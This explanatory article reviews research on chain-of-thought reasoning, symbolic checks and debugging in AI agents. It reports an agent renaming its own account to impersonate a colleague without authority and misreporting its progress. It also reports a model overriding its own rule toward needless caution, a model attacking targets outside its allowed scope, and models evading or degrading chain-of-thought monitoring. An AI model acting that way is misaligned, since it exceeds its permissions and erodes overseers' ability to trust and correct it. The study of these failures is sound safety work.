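# Chain-of-thought reasoning and symbolic structure in AI agents: control, debugging and repair

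## Agents, written reasoning and symbolic structure

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until a task ends. Its actions can include web searches, shell commands, file edits and messages to people. Before acting, the model usually works out what to do in writing. Developers hope this written reasoning improves the next action, and they read it when a run goes wrong. Some researchers expect stronger models with readable reasoning to be dependable enough by themselves, while others want to put parts of the work into plans, records and rules that an ordinary program can check.

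### The renamed account

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2024) built a simulated software firm to test agents on office work. The firm has a code host, a file server and a chat system, and a second language model plays the colleagues. In the benchmark's example task, the agent must ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then clone it (copy it to its own machine) and start a server from it. One of the released runs used Amazon's Nova Pro model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) went through that run's log step by step in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of 95 failed runs of other agent systems.

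The agent had an administrator's account on the chat system. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed the name and username on its own account to "Alex Turner", so the directory now listed two people of that name. It guessed a web address for the repository, guessed another for the company wiki and tried two web searches, and none of this worked. Then it opened a private message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, greeted him as "Alex" and asked him for the repository's address. After that it met each prompt to continue with a report that it was still waiting for Alex Turner. It did this 81 times, until the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing cloned and the account still under its false name. (Xu and colleagues describe the episode as the agent renaming *another* user to fake a shortcut. The log shows that it renamed itself.)

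Wang and colleagues borrow three terms from the older study of dependable computing to analyse such a run. A *fault* is the candidate cause of a deviation, an *error* is the wrong state that results, and a *failure* is a breach of what the user asked for. Here the fault is the decision to alter the directory when the agent could have searched it. The errors are a false entry in the directory and, later, the agent's assumption that it had asked Alex. The failure is the missing repository and server. A second failure came much earlier, when the agent edited the user directory. The task gave it no authority to do this, so the run would have breached the task's terms even if the server had come up.

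Preventing the mistake would have required something to refuse the rename, but the chat system allows administrators to rename accounts. Someone could in principle have found the mistake, since the directory listing and the header of the message to Mike Chen both showed the evidence, but nothing compared either of them with the task. A person who read only the last eighty messages would have learned that the agent was waiting. Undoing the mistake is harder, because restoring the agent to an earlier point in its own history would have removed its wrong assumption but left the account renamed. Repair requires a record that the account changed and a separate action to change it back.

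### The loop and the harness

The model in an AI agent produces only text. An ordinary program around it, the *harness*, runs the tool calls and keeps the records. In each turn of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the task, the earlier steps and any stored notes. The model then writes its reasoning and proposes an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the next prompt as an observation.

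Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of agent designs, puts one more step between proposing and executing. Write $o_t$ for the observation at turn $t$ and $m_t$ for whatever the harness retrieves from memory. The model $\pi$ then draws a proposed action $\tilde a_t$, and a set of checks $V$ determines the action $\hat a_t$ that actually runs:

$$\tilde a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t), \qquad \hat a_t = \mathrm{Validate}(V, \tilde a_t)$$

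Most of the disagreement about agents concerns the validation step. If that step approves everything, the agent is only as dependable as the model. But it can also confirm that a tool call has the right fields, compare the call with a policy, or hold a payment until a person approves it.

A run's *trajectory* is its full sequence of states, actions and observations. The Nova Pro trajectory has 201 logged events and 98 agent actions, of which only two, the rename and the message, changed anything outside the agent. A raw step count is therefore a poor measure of how demanding a run is. Wang and colleagues call a task *long-horizon* when its outcome depends on keeping state and dependencies correct over repeated interactions, however many steps that takes.

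### Chain-of-thought prompting and ReAct

Having models write out their reasoning became common after Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, that a few worked examples in the prompt could elicit it. Each example contains a question, a *chain of thought* and an answer, and a new question follows the examples. The paper defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. One test question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model replied 27. After examples that showed the working, it correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Small models wrote fluent but illogical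 reasoning, and their scores did not improve.

Two controls by Wei and colleagues showed that written reasoning helped only when it had content and came before the answer. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or wrote the reasoning after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning at all. Wei and colleagues also claimed that a chain of thought offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" and a chance to see where the reasoning went wrong. Much debugging practice still relies on this claim, though they added in the same sentence that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question. They sampled 50 correct answers from one model and found sound reasoning in 48, but this does not establish that the reasoning produced the answers. The *faithfulness* of written reasoning is how far it reflects what actually produced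 the answer or action, and reading the text is not enough to determine it.

Later in 2022, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from answering questions to taking actions, with a small formal change. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions open to the agent and $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, the agent now chooses from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation; it is only added to the context from which the model generates its next step. A thought can therefore affect the world only through a later action, and anyone who reads or edits thoughts to manage an agent relies on this link between thought and action.

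In early tests on ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best of six prompts with thoughts solved 71% of the games, and the best without thoughts solved 45%. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia passages, ReAct did slightly worse than plain chain of thought (27.4% against 29.4%). Yao and colleagues labeled a sample of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the plain chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's, because ReAct could look things up. Reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures and 16% of those from plain chain of thought. A frequent error in ReAct was a loop in which the model kept repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Nova Pro's 81 messages look like a more recent example of a similar loop.

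Yao and colleagues also proposed that people could correct an agent in mid-run by editing its thoughts. This assumes that the thoughts guide the agent's actions, which *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes. Based on its experiments, the paper attributes performance on tasks such as ALFWorld to the close similarity between the worked examples and the test problem, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions or the specific content of the thoughts. The two sets of results could both be correct. Yao and colleagues built their thought-free prompts from the same example runs, so task similarity alone would not produce the 26-point gap, but the thoughts may have helped by making the examples a fuller template to copy.

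Developers now mostly train this behavior into models. A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, with no worked examples in the prompt. Agents still use the loop of thought, action and observation.

### Symbolic structure

*Symbolic structure* means explicit objects with fixed rules of use that a program can check or execute. The Alex Turner task is small enough to illustrate four such objects.

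A typed record is a set of named fields, each accepting only one kind of value. The harness might store the contact as `{person_id: 4417, display_name: "Alex Turner", asked: false}`. Display names can change but the ID cannot, so a program that addresses messages by ID would not have treated Mike Chen or the renamed account as Alex. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that an agent on the chat service Discord recognized a changed name as fake because the permanent user ID did not match. The agent happened to compare the IDs in that channel, and the attacker then opened a new private channel under the false name. A program can compare IDs on every message in every channel.

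A state machine is a finite list of states and the permitted moves between them. For this task, the states could run from "contact unknown" through "question sent" and "reply received" to "server running". A rule could move the agent from "question sent" to "blocked" and alert a person after ten turns without a reply. That would have shortened the wait by about seventy turns, though the agent would still have spent ten turns waiting for the wrong man.

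A precondition is a condition that must hold before an action runs. For example, the action "rename an account" could require the operator to have listed directory changes as permitted for the task. This is stricter than the chat system's own test, which checked only whether the account had administrator rights.

A formal plan strings actions together so that each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes:

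| Action | Must hold before | Holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Find Alex in the directory | nothing | Alex's ID is known |
| Ask Alex for the location | Alex's ID is known | question is with Alex |
| Read the reply | question is with Alex | location is known |
| Clone the repository | location is known | repository is on disk |
| Start the server | repository is on disk | server is running |

A program can step through the table and confirm that nothing happens too early, and programs called planners can search for such a sequence. The check is correct only relative to the description of the world that somebody wrote. Here, the third row optimistically assumes that Alex will reply, which neither kind of program can establish.

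### A matter of degree

Real AI agents mix prose reasoning with formal rules. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) describe designs that combine neural networks with explicit symbols along four scales: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. The reasoning scale runs from wholly implicit reasoning, where conclusions emerge from learned similarity, to formal reasoning with defined rules of inference. Networks whose architecture encodes some knowledge fall in between, as do models that write Python code and pass it to an interpreter. They class chain of thought as informal, latent reasoning. ReAct is closer to the formal end because its tool calls have a definite meaning, even though the thoughts between them do not.

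*Converging Paradigms* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead puts chain of thought in the symbolic part of an agent, alongside predefined rules, on the view that language is itself a system of symbols. For dependability, the more useful test is whether a program can detect when a rule has been broken, which it mostly can't do when the reasoning is written in free prose.

The assurances scale measures what anyone can guarantee about the result. At one end are networks trained without stated requirements, so all checking has to happen outside them. Further along, developers turn requirements into constraints during training, or add a layer that gives zero probability to any forbidden output. At the far end, the architecture makes violations impossible. A system can sit at very different points on the two scales. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, a neural network proposes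 intermediate results for reasons nobody can read, and the proof checker Lean accepts only valid proofs. This guarantee is about as strong as any can be, and it doesn't depend on legible reasoning. An agent that explains itself fluently but has no checks on its actions is in the opposite position.

Chiatti and colleagues offer the scales as a qualitative map and say that metrics have yet to be developed, so the scales can't yet measure how much more formal one agent is than another. Designers can still use them to make a series of smaller decisions instead of choosing between two camps. For example, the designer of the chat agent could move message addressing to the formal end and leave the wording of the question entirely to the model.

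### Control and debugging

*Controllability* is how reliably an operator can make an agent meet a stated requirement. The requirement may apply to the reasoning text, such as listing the possible contacts before choosing one or writing in English, or to actions, such as never editing the user directory. Controlling one does not ensure control of the other. An agent could list the possible contacts and then rename itself anyway, and a program that refuses directory edits works the same way whatever the agent wrote beforehand. Yao and colleagues propose steering agents' actions by editing their thoughts, which works only to the extent that the actions follow from the text.

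*Debuggability* is how well a person or program can find where a failed run went wrong and change the part responsible. A system can have it without having either sort of control, and vice versa. Suppose a check had silently blocked the rename and the agent had then stalled. The operator would have had control of the action but, without a record of the refusal, little chance of explaining the stall. In the actual run, the log was complete enough for Wang and colleagues to reconstruct every step later, but nobody could use it to stop anything at the time. Debugging also requires fixing the bad step once it is found. If a model chose badly, there may be no single line to fix, whereas an engineer can add a missing precondition and test it the same afternoon.

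### The two positions

The case for relying on better models starts with how much models have improved. On TheAgentCompany, the same agent program, OpenHands, completed 8.6% of tasks with GPT-4o and 30.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, released less than a year later. (The newer model also ran on a newer version of OpenHands, so it may not account for all of the gain.) A better model might have searched the directory for Alex, and a rule about renaming would not have mattered. Symbolic structure also has drawbacks. Someone must write the rules, and rules block legitimate steps that their writers did not foresee. Chiatti and colleagues, who favor symbolic parts, acknowledge that interfaces requiring exact syntax can be brittle. Yao and colleagues attributed some of ReAct's extra reasoning errors to its fixed alternation of thought and action. On this view, the sensible safeguard is to keep reasoning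 readable and use models good enough that people seldom need to read it.

The opposing case concerns guarantees more than average performance. A better model only makes forbidden actions rarer, but an enforcement gate, a program between the agent and its environment that refuses such actions, prevents them if every action passes through it and its rule is correct. Chiatti and colleagues go further and argue that symbolic assurances will *remain* essential. They cite a 2026 result that the geometry which lets neural systems generalize by meaning also makes some interference and false recall inevitable. Their inference is weaker than it sounds, because proving that errors never vanish doesn't establish how often they occur, and a low enough rate would be acceptable for many office tasks. It has more force where a single error is unacceptable, as with irreversible payments or deletions.

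On either view, the software around the model matters, and adding more organization to it does not always help. When Xu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in a second agent program, OWL RolePlay, which divides the work among several agents, task completion fell from 8.6% to 4.0%, partly because the main agent handed browsing to another agent that kept losing its place.

How well rules work depends largely on whether anyone can write the right ones in advance. Nobody at the simulated company had thought to forbid an agent from renaming itself. A list of *permitted* actions would have blocked the renaming even though nobody foresaw it, but it would also have blocked other unplanned steps that were harmless. Any such list would have included sending a chat message, so the message to Mike Chen would still have gone through. To stop it, either a program had to compare the recipient's ID with Alex's, or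 the model had to read the name at the top of the window.

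## How written reasoning affects what an agent does

Even if the agent that greeted Mike Chen as "Alex" had read the name at the top of the window, it would still have had to conclude that Mike was the wrong person and then act on that conclusion. Written reasoning can fail at each of these steps. It can contain a false fact or draw a conclusion that its facts don't support, or the agent can do something other than what it concluded. Someone who reads the trace (the chain of thought behind a decision) also needs to know whether the text affected the action. Researchers test this by removing the reasoning, editing it or swapping in reasoning from another run, and checking whether the action changes.

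### Why writing adds computation

Most current language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose a token, the model passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A model with $L$ layers can therefore carry out about $L$ steps in sequence before it has to output something. It then reads the new token back in at the bottom of the stack, and the next pass can build on the result. After $T$ tokens of reasoning, the longest chain of dependent steps is about

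$$L(T+1).$$

With 40 layers and 200 tokens of reasoning, that comes to 8,040 steps, against 40 for an immediate answer.

Any computation deeper than the model's stack of layers has to pass through written tokens, so if a task needs many sequential steps, some of the work should show up in the text. But the words in that text could still describe something else or mean nothing. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens could sometimes replace the content of the reasoning, although rows of dots did not help the models that Wei and colleagues tested.

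Turning reasoning on can greatly improve an agent's results. In *Compositional Investigation*, C and Yashwanth gave six models five incidents in which a system of microservices (small programs that call one another over a network) had a bug. The agent had to gather evidence, connect it across services, find the faulty code and edit it. A fixed program then tried to reproduce the bug, so the scoring didn't rely on another language model. The three models that reasoned each fixed all five incidents, and the three that didn't each fixed one. One base model, grok-4-1-fast, was in both groups and fixed five incidents with reasoning and one without.

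Most of the failures were runs that never finished. C and Yashwanth infer that the chain of thought works as a controller, settling one sub-question and then moving the agent on to the next stage. The unfinished runs fit this explanation, but five incidents is a very small sample. Switching reasoning off also removes both the extra computation and whatever the text contained, so the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

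### The 2023 faithfulness tests

Two papers from 2023 developed more precise ways to test how a model's written reasoning relates to its answer. Wang (2026) summarizes both in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts. The cues influenced the models' answers, but the written explanations did not mention them. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues kept the question the same but cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or added mistakes to it, then checked whether the answer changed.

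Turpin and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning leaves out a cause of the answer, while Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning is itself a cause of the answer. People often cite these results together as evidence that chains of thought are unfaithful, but a chain of thought can do well on either test and badly on the other. For example, a hidden cue could determine which argument a model writes, and the model could then follow that argument to its answer. Most of the newer agent experiments are of the second kind, with the advantage that a program can check both the facts and the action.

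### The file-lock experiment

Mouseli and Moayedi built a small file system with three log files and a report. The agent must move every unlocked log into an archive folder, must never touch a locked file, and must leave the report locked at the end. The first observation lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file. It announces which file it flipped but not whether that file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history of events and commands, all of which stays in the prompt. A simple program that replays this history gets the right answer every time.

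They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, each of which can reason or answer directly with the same weights. Their main measure is the violation rate:

$$V = \frac{\text{moves or deletions aimed at locked files in the log folder}}{\text{all moves or deletions aimed at files in the log folder}}$$

Reasoning could lower $V$ in two ways. Writing it gives the model extra computation just before it acts, and keeping it in the prompt gives later turns some notes to consult. Mouseli and Moayedi measured the two effects separately:

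$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V(\text{no reasoning}) - V(\text{reason, then discard})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{ret}} = V(\text{reason, then discard}) - V(\text{reason and keep})$$

Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts. With reasoning, it did so in 1.4 to 2.3%, depending on how much earlier text the harness kept. Qwen3.5-9B broke the rule in 15.2% of attempts without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8% with it. For Qwen3-8B, $\Delta_{\text{gen}}$ was 20.9 percentage points and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ was 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero. Nearly all the benefit therefore remained when the harness deleted the reasoning straight after the action. But in episodes twice as long, keeping the reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

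Reasoning helped here largely by connecting a fact the model could already identify with the rule about it, and less by keeping track of the flips. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations against log files, and in 106 of them the last stated value was "locked" and nothing had flipped the file since. On similar prompts, the model could identify almost perfectly which of these unchanged files were locked, but it had still moved them. Connecting the fact with the rule takes few sequential steps, so the argument from extra computation doesn't obviously explain this benefit.

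#### Old notes

An agent's notes can cause errors when they become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi picked moments at which an earlier reply had correctly described a file as unlocked, then added an announcement that the background job had locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it had its notes, and in 10 when the harness had removed them.

Fresh reasoning made the agent respond more to the new event, but Qwen3-8B still moved the locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, the job had already flipped the same file earlier in the episode, and the model concluded in its reasoning that the file was unlocked, suggesting that it confused the new announcement with the old one. Mouseli and Moayedi therefore labeled each announcement with its position in the sequence and told the model that each was a separate event. In a rerun, unsafe moves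 fell from 26 to 13.

This is a good example of what a trace can do for debugging. The wrong conclusion was there in the text, it pointed to a cause, and the repair went into the harness as a bit of structure. (The labels had no clear effect on the agent when it didn't reason, and they changed little for Qwen3.5-9B.)

#### A correct table

If reasoning helps, does it matter what the reasoning says? To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and varied only the text just before the command. The table gives the number of violations out of all attempts to move or delete a file:

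| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| As many dots as the model's own reasoning had tokens | 27 of 58 | 21 of 53 |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 | 10 of 25 |
| An accurate table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

Neither dots nor fluent reasoning about the wrong situation reduced the share of attempts that broke the rule, so extra tokens alone weren't enough.

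Adding a state table to the prompt lowered the share of attempts that broke the rule, from 49% to 32% for Qwen3-8B. But the agent also checked less and made more than twice as many attempts, so the number of violations didn't fall. The agent still needed to work out what the table implied, because it often moved a file that the table correctly listed as locked.

The agent saw the table instead of reasoning, so this result doesn't show how it would do with both, which might work better than either alone. The result also isn't evidence against using a program that reads the same table and blocks the forbidden command.

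#### Borrowed reasoning

The swap test gives the clearest evidence that the written reasoning affects the action. Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a certain log file was locked at the start. They had the model reason about each version, then swapped the two pieces of reasoning.

With its own reasoning, neither model ever moved the locked file. With reasoning from the version where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved it in 43 of 114 pairs, even though its prompt still listed the file as locked. With the same reasoning, it moved the file in 45 pairs when the file really was unlocked, so the file's true state made almost no difference once the reasoning was fixed. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs in both cases. Qwen3-8B also followed borrowed reasoning when a flip had since changed the lock, but the closely related Qwen3.5-9B mostly didn't.

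Changing only the statements about the lock altered the move in just one pair. The agents seem to have acted more on the conclusion and plan in the text than on the stated facts. When people steer an agent by editing its thoughts, as Yao and colleagues propose, correcting a false fact may do nothing if the old plan remains later in the text.

### When the choice forms

The file-lock experiment treats a piece of reasoning as a single unit. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked within the reasoning to see when the choice forms. Their agent, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, has to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a 9-by-9 grid drawn in text. It sees the whole grid at every step, so it doesn't need to remember anything.

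They wanted to know whether bad moves come from wrong beliefs or from a failure to act on right ones. To estimate beliefs, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read properties such as the agent's position from the numbers inside the network. This gives a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each possible state $s$. They then inferred from the agent's choices how much value $g$ it places on each state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the *belief-action gap* for the chosen action is

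$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big].$$

The first term is the expected value of the best action given the estimated beliefs, and the second is the expected value of the action the agent took. If the best action is going up, with an expected value of 1.2, and the agent instead goes left, with an expected value of 0.5, the gap is 0.7. A gap of zero means the agent took the best action given its beliefs and preferences, which may still be a bad move if these are wrong.

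Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when Okcu and colleagues forced a move before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. The probes decoded the grid less accurately after reasoning, so a more accurate representation of the grid doesn't explain the improvement. On states it hadn't seen in training, the position probe named the right cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. This resembles the file-lock result, where the agent often had the relevant fact but failed to use it until it reasoned. In three cases, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its chosen direction and still walked into the wall.

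The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The gap depends on the inferred values, which predicted the agent's moves in new states only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. Okcu and colleagues fitted separate values for the two conditions, so the smaller gap after reasoning may partly reflect a better fit.

To find out when the agent settles on a move, the researchers cut off 1,276 pieces of reasoning at nearly 100,000 points in total and forced an immediate move at each one. They call the agent committed once its preferred move stops changing. The median commitment came 49% of the way through the text, after an average of six changes of preference. In 753 decisions, the text also explicitly stated the choice. The agent had committed before that statement in all but one of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

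So a decision usually doesn't happen in the sentence that announces it. Someone who debugs a run by finding "I will go left" and examining the line before it will tend to look in the wrong place. Looking for a corrected fact won't often help either. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, and the correctness of what it reported about its surroundings changed in only 14 of those cases.

Another experiment by Okcu and colleagues suggests that the second half of the reasoning can still affect the agent's choice. At selected points, they inserted one sentence asserting that the agent's second choice was correct. When the agent gave its current favorite a probability below 0.7, the inserted sentence changed the preferred move every time. Even at 0.95 or above, it did so in 62.5% of cases, while a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6%. The text the model went on to write didn't change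 its settled preference, but different text could have. When they tried to steer the agent by pushing its internal numbers toward a particular move, they succeeded 3.6% of the time, no better than with a random push of the same size.

### From stated decision to action

Poker lets researchers test the last two links separately, because a program can compute what follows from the agent's own numbers. Wang ran a Texas Hold'em simulator with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner. In one setup, the agent had to reason, write its decision on a labeled line, and then output the action in a format the simulator could execute.

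The action contradicted the labeled decision in 0.7% of cases for Haiku, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a parser that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", the apparent mismatch rose to 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. The models mention several poker moves before picking one, and the parser often took the wrong one. When a paper reports a high rate of unfaithful reasoning, readers should therefore check how the researchers extracted the conclusion.

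The low figures are good news, but they cover only the short step from the labeled decision to the action immediately after it. DeepSeek-Reasoner produced the label in only 62% of its responses, so its 1.4% figure doesn't cover the other 38%.

The step from reasoning to decision was much weaker. Wang had Haiku write down its equity (the estimated chance of winning), the pot odds (the cost of calling as a share of the pot after the call), the rule and the decision. The rule was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. In one hand, the agent wrote an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, copied out the rule correctly and decided to call. The rule required a raise, because the equity exceeded the pot odds by 0.253. The agent explained that its hand had only "marginal strength".

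Haiku departed from the reference action in 731 of 1,928 decisions, and Wang could sort 653 of these by cause. The agent misapplied its own rule in 33.4% of the 653 and made a poor equity estimate in 37.8%, and the rest were close calls. Of the 218 misapplications, 99.5% erred toward caution. Arithmetic errors would have gone both ways, so the cause looks more like a habit of hedging that overrides the agent's calculations. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically roughly halved the misapplications, from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%.

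A few lines of code that applied the rule to the agent's two numbers would have eliminated the misapplications. The code would not have corrected the wrong estimates, which were slightly more common, and would still have acted on them. How much such code helps also depends on the model. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, misapplied rules made up only 8.4% of the errors that Wang could classify, and bad estimates made up about half.

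Wang also tried putting the rule in the prompt without asking for written reasoning. Haiku's decisions then matched the reference 54.6% of the time, compared with 53.1% without the rule. Flash-Lite's match rate fell from 55.9% to 49.3%. As with the table of locks, giving the model correct information didn't ensure that the model used it.

### GPT-6 Astra

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and there is some reason to think that the link between text and action is weakening in frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial fall in *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behavior from its chain of thought. To measure it, OpenAI has Astra perform a task, then has a second model read the reasoning and answer a question about what Astra did, such as whether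 a planted hint influenced Astra's answer or whether its code cheats on the tests.

Astra scored below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed at greater lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence, including many that were empty or nearly so. This explanation is less alarming than systematic concealment, but the effect on a person debugging a run is similar, because there is less to read.

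A smaller part of the gap remained even in long traces. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning left out this influence and gave what looked like an independent justification. Turpin and colleagues described the same omission in 2023 in far weaker models. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Across the whole suite, an observer who saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with its predecessor, though seeing the reasoning still helped a good deal.

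OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to, though probably only on tasks that need little reasoning.

The same system card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute measured the difficulty of competition math problems that Astra can solve 50% of the time without written reasoning. Difficulty is expressed in minutes, and Astra reached 30.9, compared with 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its figure. If the gain is even partly real, many decisions that once required written reasoning no longer do.

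The institute also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed and had more unclear phrases, though people could generally follow it. Outside users see only summaries of the reasoning, and in long simulated hacking runs up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

An agent may not act on its reasoning even when that reasoning is complete. The institute placed Astra in simulated security exercises with internet access that seemed to be on by accident. In a subset of runs that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra wrote about the limits of its task every time, yet it often attacked targets outside them. As in the poker result, but with higher stakes, the agent overrode a relevant consideration in its own trace. An operator who searched these traces for signs that the agent knew its limits would have found them even in the runs where it attacked outside targets.

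#### Computation that leaves no text

Astra's design attracted attention for another reason. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reports that part of the model uses *recurrent depth*, also called a looped transformer. The model sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before it writes a token. If a model has $L$ layers and passes through a block of $b$ of them $k$ times, each token gets about

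$$L + (k-1)b$$

sequential steps instead of $L$. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. That makes it 44 layers deep without any new weights.

With two passes, looping is no harder to understand than a deeper model. The concern is about large $k$, where a model could use repeated passes to do reasoning that it now has to write out. OpenAI researchers told critics that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Astra still writes a chain of thought, which OpenAI measured at many lengths, so Kahn's description of the final answer as a looped model's only natural-language output is too strong for Astra. Several experts Kahn consulted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent it sets, because other companies might take looping further.

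It isn't clear how much looping contributed to the fall in monitorability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said at the time that he expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Pachocki (2026) gives three in *An Alien Mind*: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything.

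Two months later, the company gave architecture a larger role in its account. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that both better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. They expect monitoring to become harder as models scale.

All of these measurements concern Astra, the September model. OpenAI released a successor on November 17 with its own report, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Astra's figures shouldn't be assumed to apply to the newer model.

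### What a reader of the trace can rely on

An explicit decision in a fixed field just before the action is the safest thing to rely on. In the poker study, this decision matched the action at least 98% of the time, and a program can catch the mismatches by comparing the two on every turn. A decision pieced together from free text is much less trustworthy.

When an agent takes a wrong action, the reasoning written before it is a reasonable place to look for the source of the error, because changing the reasoning changed the action in both experiments that tried it. But a stated fact may be out of date, and even a correct one may not have influenced the plan. It is better to check facts against the log, and to recompute the conclusion wherever a rule makes that possible, than to judge whether the argument reads well.

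Omissions are the weakest evidence a reasoning trace provides about what influenced an agent. If a trace doesn't mention a hint, a user's opinion or a forbidden shortcut, that is little reason to think it had no effect, and an empty trace doesn't rule out any influence.

How far these results carry over to current models depends on the task. The swap and insertion tests used models of 8 to 20 billion parameters, in worlds with four files or a few dozen open squares. A frontier model might make such small choices before writing any reasoning, so swapping that reasoning could have less effect. On problems too long for a model to solve without writing, the argument from sequential steps still applies, and the text should remain informative. But many single steps in an agent's work, such as renaming an account, take one command and hardly any thought.

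## Giving instructions about the reasoning itself

An operator can ask an agent to think more before a step like renaming an account. For example, the operator might tell it to list everyone who matches a name before messaging anyone, or to quote the part of the task that permits a change before making it. Because outdated notes caused trouble in the file-lock experiment, an operator might also want the agent to reason only from the event log. Other instructions concern the form of the reasoning text. A support team in Madrid may need it in Spanish, and a length limit keeps costs down. An engineer may want it in JSON so that a script can confirm that each required check is there.

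Until recently, most models didn't follow instructions about their reasoning, even when they followed the same instructions in their answers.

### ReasonIF

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 math, science and common-sense questions with one instruction each about the reasoning. There are six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, write in JSON, use only capitals, and use no commas. The last two have little practical use, but a program can check them easily. The score is the share of outputs that comply:

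$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x_i, \hat y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an instruction, $\hat y_i$ is the model's output, and $g$ equals 1 if the relevant part of the output obeys the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. The accuracy of the answer is a separate measure. In one example, the prompt told DeepSeek-R1 to reason about 10 + 5 in fewer than five words. The model broke the limit by first discussing it, then correctly answered 15.

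Kwon and colleagues gave six open models two versions of each question. One version applied the instruction to the reasoning trace. The other asked the model to set out its reasoning in the visible response and applied the instruction there. On average, the models complied 57.3% of the time in the response and 15.6% in the trace. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance rate in the trace, at about 25%, compared with 78.7% in its responses.

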